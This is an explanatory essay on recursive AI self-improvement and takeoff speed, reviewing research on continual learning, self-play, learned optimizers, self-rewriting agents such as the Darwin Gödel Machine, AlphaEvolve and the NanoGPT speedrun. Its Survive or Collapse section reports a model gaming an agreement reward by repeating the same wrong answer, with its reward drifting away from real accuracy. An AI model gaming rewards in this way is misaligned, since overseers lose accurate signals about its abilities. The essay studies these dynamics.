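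More efficient algorithms can also shorten a training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* expects past efficiency gains to continue, which would progressively speed up both experiments and training runs. But any part of a gain used to train a more capable model doesn't shorten the loop. If training becomes four times as efficient, a company could train a model of the same ability in about three weeks instead of three months, or use the full three months to train one with four times the effective compute. It could also split the gain and train a model with twice the effective compute in six weeks.

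Companies can also keep improving a finished model with post-training, as OpenAI did for 18 months with one base model. Chan and colleagues mention this workaround but say it is unclear how far it can go. Training time does not seem enough to stop a takeoff, though it makes a takeoff within weeks much less plausible. When the AI workforce improved only every three months, the accelerating loop described earlier took 27 months instead of 17.

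A shortage of data would affect some abilities more than others. Human demonstrations become less useful as AI overtakes the people who provide them. Self-training can fill the gap in programming and AI research, where a system can test its own attempts. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to rely more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier and more expensive. Adding AI researchers would not make cells grow faster. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that companies also need time to learn from customers what their models do well and badly. The loop could therefore run fast on data that AI generates, while AI could still lack much of the knowledge people want it to have.

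### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 50 hours, and AI can do everything except five hours of choosing the question and judging the results. If AI does its 45 hours of work ten times faster, the project takes 9.5 hours, and the company finishes projects 5.3 times as fast. If AI does its part a hundred times faster, the overall speed-up is 9.2 times. If AI does its part instantly, the five hours remain, and the speed-up is exactly 10 times. In general,

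total speed-up = 1 ÷ (human share + AI share ÷ AI speed-up),

so a 10% remainder that nobody speeds up caps the total at 10×. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the example of a process that is 95% automated, where the remaining 5% could be taste, creativity or bureaucracy. That 5% would cap the speed-up at 20×. Even a 10% remainder, which would cap it at 10×, would leave room for a sharp takeoff. If half the work remained, the cap would be 2×, which would rule out a sharp takeoff.

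The part of research that AI can't do can also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways AI can improve. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Gains in efficiency speed up the automated part, but only gains in capability shrink the human part. Models of AI progress that treat better AI as simply more researchers leave out this difference.

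The cap rises tenfold each time the human share shrinks to a tenth of what it was. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that fast enough automation can overcome the drag from hard-to-automate tasks. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

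Their model has sources of growth besides better software. AI also speeds up research in other sectors, including hardware, and higher output pays for more research. The six-year figure is therefore weak evidence of what software research could do with a fixed stock of chips. The model also doesn't establish that automation will advance fast enough. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody has the data to determine which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would hold back the rest.

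### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects about language models, thinks such limits will keep AI from taking off. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development, but he expects friction to cancel much of the gain from each round of self-improvement. He thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

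Lambert's main objection is that automated research is too narrow. AI agents can already run experiments to lower a single measure of error, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and keep an improvement in one area from damaging another. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that was supposed to find new architectures and settings automatically but never changed his job.

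He also doubts that companies can use huge numbers of agents well. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem. Copies of one model tend to propose similar solutions, so adding more leads to a lot of repetition. People will also still decide who gets the compute, though he doesn't expect this to slow research much. Companies may let agents freely run experiments that cost less than a million dollars a day, but are unlikely to let them do the same with billions.

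The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by a roughly constant number of points each time effective compute is multiplied by the same factor, so a straight line on the index represents exponential growth in effective compute. On this measure, Lambert's forecast of linear progress means that the present pace will continue. Progress could still accelerate despite friction, because a loop that loses half its potential gains can speed up if the other half is large enough. Lambert doesn't estimate how much would be lost.

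Trammell's essay contains the best reply to Lambert on the number of agents, although he wasn't responding to Lambert. He treats dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results as a technology that research can improve. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is one example. He expects a large one-time gain over human teams because AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment records instantly. After that, the outcome depends on how fast coordination improves. If it keeps pace with the growth in AI researchers, it doesn't weaken the feedback loop. If it falls behind them but still outpaces the technology as a whole, the explosion comes more slowly. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

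Trammell agrees with Lambert that today's agents are too alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks developers should eventually be able to train AI systems to differ from one another more than people do.

This is a good answer to Lambert's claim that adding agents must soon stop helping, but a weaker answer to his point about narrowness. Well-coordinated agents could still spend all their time improving the wrong measure. To avoid that, they would need better judgement about what to work on, which means more capable agents rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues cite early evidence that AI sometimes predicts better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. That is encouraging for automation, but picking the better of two proposed ideas is easier than steering a whole research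 programme.

Trammell proposes testing the limits of coordination by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then improve the software that coordinates the agents and measure how much larger the group can get before this happens.

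## What would have to change for a model to train itself?

Models that do AI research still have to train another model to test most of their ideas, however well they work together. People improve more easily, by learning from one day's work before they start the next. If a model could do that, a round of improvement might take hours instead of months. Current training methods prevent this in several ways, and researchers have tried to change most of them.

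### Frozen weights

When a company finishes training a model, it stops running gradient descent, so the model's weights no longer change. The model can still use its context, the text it can read during a task, and a harness can save notes for later. But a model that works out a difficult method on Monday can use it on Tuesday only if the harness puts the right note back into its context. Continual learning would remove this limit by letting the weights keep changing as the model works on new tasks.

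The difficulty is that training a model on new data tends to make it worse on earlier data or tasks. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this catastrophic forgetting and reports that it is a practical problem for language models.

The example with one weight shows how training on a new task can worsen performance on an old one. Suppose task A has the error (w − 3)² and training has brought w to 3. Task B has the error (w − 5)². Training only on B then moves w to 5, and the error on A rises from 0 to 4. Training on both tasks together would have brought w to 4, with an error of 1 on each. A real model has billions of weights, so some setting may suit both tasks well, but training on B alone doesn't direct the weights towards it. A company can avoid this by mixing old data into the new, but it then has to repeat part of the earlier training every time.

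*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it, and gradient descent trains a copy of the model on those notes. The copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Further training makes the model more likely to write notes like the ones that led to better answers.

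They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before it had seen the passages, and only 33.5% after training on the passages themselves. Training on its own notes brought it to 39.7%. After two rounds of learning to write better notes it reached 47.0%, and further rounds added less and less. Training on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, brought it to a slightly lower 46.3%.

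In a second test, which used visual puzzles, a smaller model chose how to vary the example puzzles and which settings, such as the step size, to use for its own training. Its choices led to a correct answer in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it had practised choosing. But the test had only eight puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked ones that the model could solve with the right settings.

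SEAL did not solve forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, its answers about earlier ones gradually got worse. Testing each set of notes also takes 30 to 45 seconds, because each test trains and examines a copy of the model. One round used 50 passages with five sets of notes each, which would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model's instructions for changing itself could in principle be any program. In practice, SEAL and the follow-up let the model choose only its training data and settings, then update the weights with a fixed rule that people chose.

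In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) addressed forgetting by using one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question and an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes its own answer, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point, and gradient descent moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Ordinary training on the expert's answers pulls the model towards the expert's way of writing. The teacher stays closer to the model's own way of writing, so the student has less to change.

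The researchers trained a model on chemistry questions, then the use of software tools, then medical reasoning, and it kept each earlier skill as it learned the next. With ordinary training, each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began. They also taught the model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. The model got 89% of the answers fully right, compared with 80% after ordinary training. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, it got 98%, compared with 80%. The method took about 2.5 times as much compute as ordinary training. It also failed with a model of 3 billion weights, which was too weak to learn much from the examples when it acted as the teacher.

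A series of three skills is short, and later work is less encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a similar teacher that sees feedback, such as error messages, instead of an expert's answer. In training on one set of coding problems, its method, SDPO, balanced learning against forgetting better than GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning that scores whole attempts. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, and got the opposite result.

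SDPO learned faster at first, raising the score on competition mathematics from 33% to 56%, while GRPO reached 45%. By the end of the series, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34%, and its tool-use score was 10%, down from the original model's 49%. A version whose teacher changed along with the student fell to nearly zero after the third subject. GRPO ended above the original model in every category, so it was the better method for continual learning, at least over four subjects.

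Google's proposal goes further by changing the model's design. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) treat a model and its training as a set of learning problems, one inside another. Their system, HOPE, combines a memory with a part that can modify itself, so learning doesn't have to stop when training ends. They report promising results on continual learning, language modelling and long documents. These results make the design plausible, but they don't show that a model could keep improving over many rounds, which a takeoff would require.

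### Tasks and answers from outside

Even if the weights could keep changing, gradient descent would need an error or a score to work from, and people have usually supplied the tasks that produce it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, reduced this dependence on people. Its developers trained one version by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, rewarding right answers without first showing it any worked reasoning. But *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this approach still relies on questions and answers that experts put together.

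Absolute Zero removes those collections. One model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out one of the three from the other two, and Python checks its answer. To keep the tasks at a useful difficulty, the model's reward for proposing a task is

1 − the fraction of attempts that solve it,

except that it gets nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A task that the model solves one time in four earns a reward of 0.75, while an impossible one earns none.

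This raised the average score on separate coding and mathematics tests by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-weight model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-made questions. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

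The "zero" refers only to this last stage of training. Each model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and people had created Python and chosen the kinds of task. The experiment shows that a capable model can set itself useful exercises when a machine can check them, as it can in much of programming.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) examined how much checking such a loop needs. Their model proposed Python programs and predicted what they would print. A filter admitted a program to the training data only if it ran without failing and gave the same output twice. They trained the model with and without this filter, and rewarded it either for correct predictions or for the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. They repeated the test in a tiny programming language in which every program has a single definite output.

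| Filter | Reward for | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | correct answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | correct answers | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | agreement | under 1% | 18–38% |

With the filter on, the model learned almost as much from a reward for agreement among its attempts as from a reward for correct answers. Most of its attempts presumably agreed because they were right. Without the filter, the proposer produced programs whose output varied from run to run, and even the reward for correct answers became useless. The reward for agreement was worse, because the model could get the maximum by giving the same wrong answer every time.

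A weak filter can also hide the problem for a while. When the filter let through 5% of the faulty programs, the gap between the model's reward and its real accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. But accuracy on a separate test of the same skill didn't collapse until the filter let through 40%, so a company that watched only the test scores would notice the problem late.

### Why self-training levels off

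A good filter keeps the loop stable but doesn't ensure that the model keeps improving. R-Zero, another system with a proposer and a solver, treats the solver's most common answer as correct. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion weights. The model's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems, with one attempt at each, peaked at 43% in the fourth round and fell to 29% by the fifteenth. The number of different correct methods it found in eight attempts at each problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

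Their explanation is that each round's data soon adds little to the previous round's. They measured this by training a small language model on one round's questions and answers and testing how well it predicted the next round's. By the third round, the new data was no harder to predict than the old. From then on, the model was mostly training on answers it could already give, which made those answers more likely and the alternatives less likely.

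Short experiments can miss a later decline. *R-Diverse* (2026) penalises questions that repeat earlier ones or test the same skill in different words, and its scores were still rising after five rounds. But in the 15-round comparison, every method's scores rose, levelled off and then declined. Stopping in time avoids the decline but doesn't restart the improvement. Adding carefully selected outside problems raised the average mathematics score by a further 2.1 points.

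By far the longest run was in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which used about 3,300 theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. For each theorem the model hadn't yet proved, a copy of the model wrote an easier, related one to practise on. In earlier systems, the problem writer had learned to produce long, contrived statements that were difficult but taught the solver little. Bailey and colleagues added another copy as a guide, which scored each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. Without the guide, more than 80% of the practice theorems ended up as awkward "this or that" statements.

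With the guide, the 7-billion-weight model kept proving new theorems for 200 rounds. By the end, it had proved more of the set than a 671-billion-weight version could in four attempts at each theorem. This comparison favors the small model, which made eight attempts at every theorem in every round, about 1,600 in all, and learned between rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems is a fairer comparison. The curve that Bailey and colleagues fitted to the self-play run levels off 7% higher than the one they fitted to the reinforcement learning run. So a better procedure postponed the plateau and raised it somewhat.

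A model that trains itself to prove theorems may not have to plateau. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves that the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are connected well enough for the system to keep reaching new ones from those it has already proved. It is still unknown whether real mathematics is connected in this way, or whether a real model learns as reliably as the proof assumes.

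Outside such fields, the model has nothing like Lean to check its answers. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) contrasts language with Go, where the rules specify the legal moves and the objective. A model could grade its own essays or research plans, but the grades would be only as good as its judgement, and the solver could learn to exploit their weaknesses. The paper's method for producing more varied questions helped a little, raising the score of a model with 8 billion weights by 4.4 points on average.

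A model that trains on its own output with no check loses knowledge even if it makes no mistakes. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions some fact, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand documents for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. In that case the successor can't learn it, and neither can any later model that trains only on the successor's writing. Researchers call this model collapse. Rare facts and unusual ways of doing things disappear first, and what remains becomes more uniform. Adding the new documents to the original data, instead of replacing it, keeps the fact available.

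A careful company can therefore avoid collapse, so collapse doesn't rule out a takeoff. The plateau is more important. Self-training adds something new only if a round brings in information the weights didn't already hold, from a program that runs, a proof that passes or an experiment in the world. AI research produces such information, but its experiments take much longer than checking a proof.

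### One bit per attempt

Even a perfect check may return very little information. Ord has pointed out that a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes with probability p, an attempt provides on average

−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits.

A pass/fail reward provides an average of 1 bit of information per attempt when the model passes half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it passes one time in a hundred and 0.01 bits when it passes one time in a thousand. An attempt at a hard problem can easily run to 10,000 tokens, so the reward then provides at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token.

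Pre-training gets a signal from every token. For the model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens discussed earlier, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives an average error of about 2.8 bits (1.93 nats) per token. A better model could remove only about 0.35 bits (0.24 nats) of that. Over 10,000 tokens, this adds up to roughly 3,500 bits, while the reward provides at most one bit.

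The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage, because some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model can still learn from web pages is names, phrasing and trivia, whereas one bit about whether a proof works is directly relevant to a valuable skill. But the reward for a long attempt doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Gradient descent makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, including the useless ones, so it takes many attempts to distinguish the useful steps.

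The formula also explains why R-Zero rewards its proposer most for questions on which about half of the solver's answers agree. A pass-or-fail reward is most informative when the chance of passing is one half. Choosing such questions keeps the information from each reward close to one bit, which is the most a pass-or-fail reward can provide.

As tasks get longer, each bit of feedback takes more compute. A model that learned to do AI research only from a verdict of "better" or "not better" on each training run might use a week of a large cluster's time to get one bit. Human researchers learn far more from a run because they look at how the error fell, where training became unstable and which abilities improved. A model would have to learn from these details too.

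Self-distillation is one way to do that. In SDPO, the teacher is given the error message and provides a target for every token of the attempt, so the student learns which parts to change. In the single-subject tests in *Denser ≠ Better*, training on coding problems with SDPO raised the score on a separate coding benchmark from 46.7% to 60.1%, while training with GRPO left it almost unchanged at 46.8%.

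The teacher gives the student a signal for every token, but both start from the same weights, so the teacher's only new information comes from the feedback. The rest of its targets reflect the model's own habits, good and bad, and the student copies those too. When Wang and colleagues also trained the student on the teacher's long chains of reasoning, results improved in tool use but got worse in mathematics and science. Updating the teacher slightly at every step was also harmful. Updating it only every tenth step, by an equivalent amount, raised the average score from 65% to 72%. Denser signals can therefore make learning much faster within one subject, but they also make it easier for a model to reinforce its own mistakes.

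### Sharpening or new ability

Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts the model makes, so a model that never produces a correct solution has no success to learn from. Reinforcement learning may therefore only make a model more consistent at things its base model could already do occasionally.

Researchers test for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

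pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 50%, the model becomes 50 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt, but only about 1.6 times as likely to succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but that the base models did better when each had many. The training had made some solutions more likely and others too rare to find. Researchers at NVIDIA disputed this the same year, reporting that a model they trained for longer, on a wider range of tasks, solved some problems its base model never solved, however many attempts the base model had.

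Later experiments support parts of both positions. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that Absolute Zero's training also makes a model's answers less varied, and that this happens faster when the proposer learns along with the solver. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* reports a 15-round R-Zero run in which the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts rose slightly, from 74% in the second round to 75% in the fourth, and then fell to 56% as sharpening destroyed abilities.

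But narrowing isn't inevitable. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their method kept its advantage over the base model with up to 128 attempts per problem. Their teacher saw expert answers, however, so some of the new ability came from outside. Bailey and colleagues, who had no expert answers, found that a standard form of reinforcement learning did badly on the Lean theorems because the model's attempts became too alike. A version that learned only from problems the model solved at most half the time did best among the methods without self-play, and practice theorems then improved the model further.

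As the dispute stands, the outcome depends on how the model is trained. Long training on a fixed set of problems tends to make the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, then reduce the variety of solutions it produces. Training on new problems that are slightly too hard for the model, with a reliable way to check its answers, can add solutions that the base model would almost never have found.

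Sharpening can also make a large difference on long projects. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. It then completes the project about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% a step, it completes the project 36% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes it has gained the ability to carry out the project. Much of AI research is long work of this kind, so a model could become much more useful at it without entirely new ideas.

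How far this can go also depends on compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, attributes part of the faster progress since 2024 to companies scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base. It forecast slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute and companies could no longer scale it up so quickly.

### Weights that the model can't read

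The most direct form of self-improvement would be for a model to find a weakness in its own weights and fix it without any training, as a programmer fixes a bug. But the weights aren't organized by function, and one weight may contribute to many unrelated abilities.

The number of weights is a smaller obstacle than it seems. A model with 70 billion weights would need about 10²² operations to read all of them, at one token per weight. That is less than 2% of the compute for training it on 1.4 trillion tokens. It would have to read them in pieces, since no model can take in 70 billion tokens at once, and after reading them all it still would not know what any of them meant.

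Interpretability is the field that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. To guide self-editing, it would first have to identify the weights behind an ability, such as noticing a flaw in an experiment. Some methods already try to locate and change the weights that hold a single fact, but a fact is far simpler than good judgement. Interpretability would then have to predict how a change affects everything else the model does. Otherwise the model would have to test each edit, which would be another kind of trial and error.

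A model that edited itself by understanding its own network would also have to beat gradient descent, either by finding changes that gradient descent misses or by finding the same ones with less computation. Each training step calculates the slope of the loss for every weight at once, which takes only about twice as much computation as producing the outputs. The model might do better by copying a useful structure from one part of the network to another, which gradient descent may never do through a series of small steps. But the history of hand-built knowledge in AI suggests that beating gradient descent would be difficult.

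Even a partial understanding of a model's weights could help. If researchers used interpretability to find out why a model fails at some kind of task, they could choose better training data and correct the failure with gradient descent. The model would only need to understand its weights well enough to improve the next round of training.

### What a takeoff would need

Frozen models that can't read their own weights could still automate AI research, because they could train their successors. But a takeoff by this route would require those successors to be better at research. The improvement could come from more efficient pre-training, or from reinforcement learning that adds new abilities instead of only sharpening old ones. Either could be enough, but reinforcement learning would become much more important if pre-training ran short of human text. Further improvement would then depend on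 tasks that AI can create and reliably check. Code and formal proofs already qualify, but AI can check whether it chose a promising line of research only through experiments that take a long time.

Denser learning signals would help by reducing the number of attempts, and therefore the compute, needed to learn each new ability. Reading weights would also help, but the loop can work without it.

Continual learning would mainly save time. In the earlier accelerating example, a workforce that improved continuously instead of every three months finished ten months sooner, but software progress accelerated in both cases.

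That calculation assumes that a frozen model can do the research. A researcher on a long project builds up a sense of what works, and much of it never gets written down. If notes and long contexts can't replace this, frozen models may remain good assistants that start each session without it, and a takeoff would require continual learning. *METR Time Horizons* lists continual learning among the open problems whose solution could make models useful enough to speed up research inside AI companies.

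## Can AI invent better ways of training AI?

Researchers have tried to automate the search for better training procedures using programs that test many variants, programs that rewrite their own code, and AI agents that run experiments. Most of these attempts produced some gain. Whether such gains could contribute to a takeoff depends on whether the AI found a new method or only better settings, whether the method also helps larger models, and whether it makes the next discovery easier.

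### Learned update rules

In meta-learning, researchers add an outer search that varies the update rule of gradient descent and keeps the versions that train models best.

In the example with one weight, five steps reduce the error from 9 to about 0.97 with a step size of 0.1, and to about 0.05 with a step size of 0.2. An outer search could compare the two, select the larger step size and continue until it reached 0.5, which needs only one step. This takes a lot of computation, because every comparison requires complete training runs. The result may also work only for the problem used in the search. If the error were four times as steep, 4(w − 3)², a step size of 0.5 would triple the weight's distance from 3 at every step.

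Early learned optimizers had both problems. In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the update rule with a small neural network that calculated each step from the slopes. It beat standard rules on problems like those it was trained on, but it could fail after a small change in the design of the network it was training. In 2022, Google researchers used about 4,000 chip-months to train an optimizer called VeLO on a huge variety of small tasks. VeLO needed no manual tuning, but it became less reliable on models and training runs much larger than those it was trained on.

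*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a more recursive experiment from 2021, in which Luke Metz and colleagues had a population of learned optimizers train themselves. The optimizers started out random and learned slowly, then sped up as they became better at training themselves. This is the kind of feedback loop Good described, but it ran on small tasks, and people had fixed the optimizers' design, so the loop could adjust only their weights.

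Such a search may find more to improve in reinforcement learning. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often adapt reinforcement learning algorithms from other kinds of learning, even though those algorithms don't suit it well. Many reinforcement learning algorithms have the agent predict its future reward in each situation and learn from its errors. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) let an outer search decide both what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. The search used only toy problems, but the rule it found also worked, to a degree, on Atari video games.

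*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) did this on a much larger scale with a system called DiscoRL, in which many agents play many games. A neural network serves as the learning rule. It takes as input what happened to each agent and sets targets for that agent's actions and predictions, and gradient descent moves the agent towards those targets. An outer loop then adjusts the rule in whatever direction makes the updated agents score higher. Nobody specifies what some of the predictions should mean.

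The rule that the search found using 57 Atari games scored 13.86 on those games, more than earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The rule also worked on games the search had never used, such as NetHack, and a rule found using more varied environments was stronger still.

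DiscoRL found a whole training method rather than a single setting, and the method also worked outside the games used to discover it. But it trained game-playing agents rather than language models, and it didn't train the network that discovered it, because the outer loop still used ordinary gradient descent. Oh and colleagues think that automated methods may one day lead the design of such algorithms, because they improve with more data and compute. If so, companies with better insights will still need a lot of compute, since they will use it to search for those insights.

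### Programs that rewrite their own code

A program that could rewrite any part of itself could improve far more than just an update rule. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an ideal version of such a program, called the Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the machine rewrites its code only after proving that the change increases its expected utility, a measure of how well it will achieve its goal. The proof must also show that making the change now is better than searching for a better one.

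Nobody can write such proofs for modern AI. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool for running tests, which sounds useful for a coding agent but may confuse an agent whose setup it doesn't fit. The practical way to find out whether the tool helps is to try it.

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine started with one coding agent, made of a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent, which studied the logs of its own attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new agent then took a programming test. The system kept every agent that could still edit code, including mediocre ones, because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. It was most likely to pick agents with high scores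 and few descendants.

On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the success rate rose from 20% to 50%, and the final agent did about as well as the best open-source agent designed by people. The agents had added ways to view part of a file, replace an exact piece of text, and have a model pick the best of several attempts. These are useful engineering ideas, but none of them is a new way of training a model.

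Part of the measured gain was probably luck, because a system that tests many agents on a few tasks and picks the highest scorer tends to pick one that was lucky as well as good. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% of the full set, while the original agent solved about 14% of both. Nearly a third of the apparent gain therefore disappeared on the full set.

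But the loop was recursive, because better coding agents were also better at improving coding agents. When the original agent wrote every modification in a comparison run, progress slowed much earlier than when the improved agents modified themselves. The improvements also carried over to a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original tools and 59.5% with the evolved ones.

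However, the Darwin Gödel Machine could not have produced Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself. Zhang and colleagues left letting agents rewrite their own training scripts for future work, because training a model takes so much compute. Even without training a model, one run took about two weeks.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well its descendants do, because the agent that programs best may not be the best one to modify further. Live-SWE-Agent builds itself new tools while it works on a problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, human-designed procedure to choose which agents to modify. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. These systems still mostly change the software around a model.

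AlphaEvolve comes closer to a full loop, because it sped up training for the Gemini models it runs on. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a fast Gemini model proposes many changes to a program, a more powerful one adds deeper suggestions, and an automatic test scores each new version. The best versions become the starting points for more changes.

One of these programs divides a large matrix multiplication, an operation that training repeats constantly, into pieces that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve's version ran 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took up about 5% of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have shortened training by only about 5%. The gain held at the largest scale, because Google measured it in Gemini's own training. But AlphaEvolve changed only how the chip carried out the multiplication, not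 what the model learned.

At the present pace, algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 4.5 months. Doubling it takes about 70 savings of 1%, so AlphaEvolve would have to find one every two days to match that pace by itself. Its search took days instead of weeks of expert work, so perhaps a large number of such searches could match it. The recursive effect is much weaker, because a Gemini model that costs 1% less to train doesn't propose better programs unless Google spends the savings on making it more capable.

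AlphaEvolve has also changed learning procedures. Starting from a bare outline of a program, it designed much of a gradient-based search for faster ways to multiply matrices, including changes to the optimizer, the starting weights and the error function. That search found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that AlphaEvolve also found learning algorithms that beat the best existing ones for games in which players can't see everything. These discoveries are closer to insights than the Gemini change, but they don't improve language model training.

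Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly to design its chips. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Klarna probably gained much more than Google because Google had already optimized its code more thoroughly.

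### The NanoGPT speedrun

These gains are hard to judge without knowing how much effort the same improvements would take people. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public project, allows that comparison. Volunteers train a small language model (124 million weights) to a fixed error on eight graphics chips, as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold speed-up. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that most of the speed-up came from doing less computation rather than doing the same computation faster, so it mainly reflects better algorithms.

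METR (April 2026) sorted the first 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times faster.

One of the inventions was Muon, an optimizer that evens out each update so that a few strong directions in the gradient don't dominate. Developers have since used it for very large models, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. People found this improvement to gradient descent using a small model on eight chips, and it remained useful at a scale thousands of times larger. This suggests that people can find at least some insights without frontier-scale experiments.

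In July, METR (2026) estimated how much work the human improvements had taken. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind each record, then raised its estimates to match the contributors' memories. The result was about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% speedup, leaving out much of the time people spent reading and thinking. This figure stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the growth equation, that would put β near zero, which means that improvements weren't getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

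METR then gave the task to six AI models. Each started from record 78, which took about 86 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments on 32 chips. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At $2,500 for each 1%, people would have achieved about 4% with the same budget.

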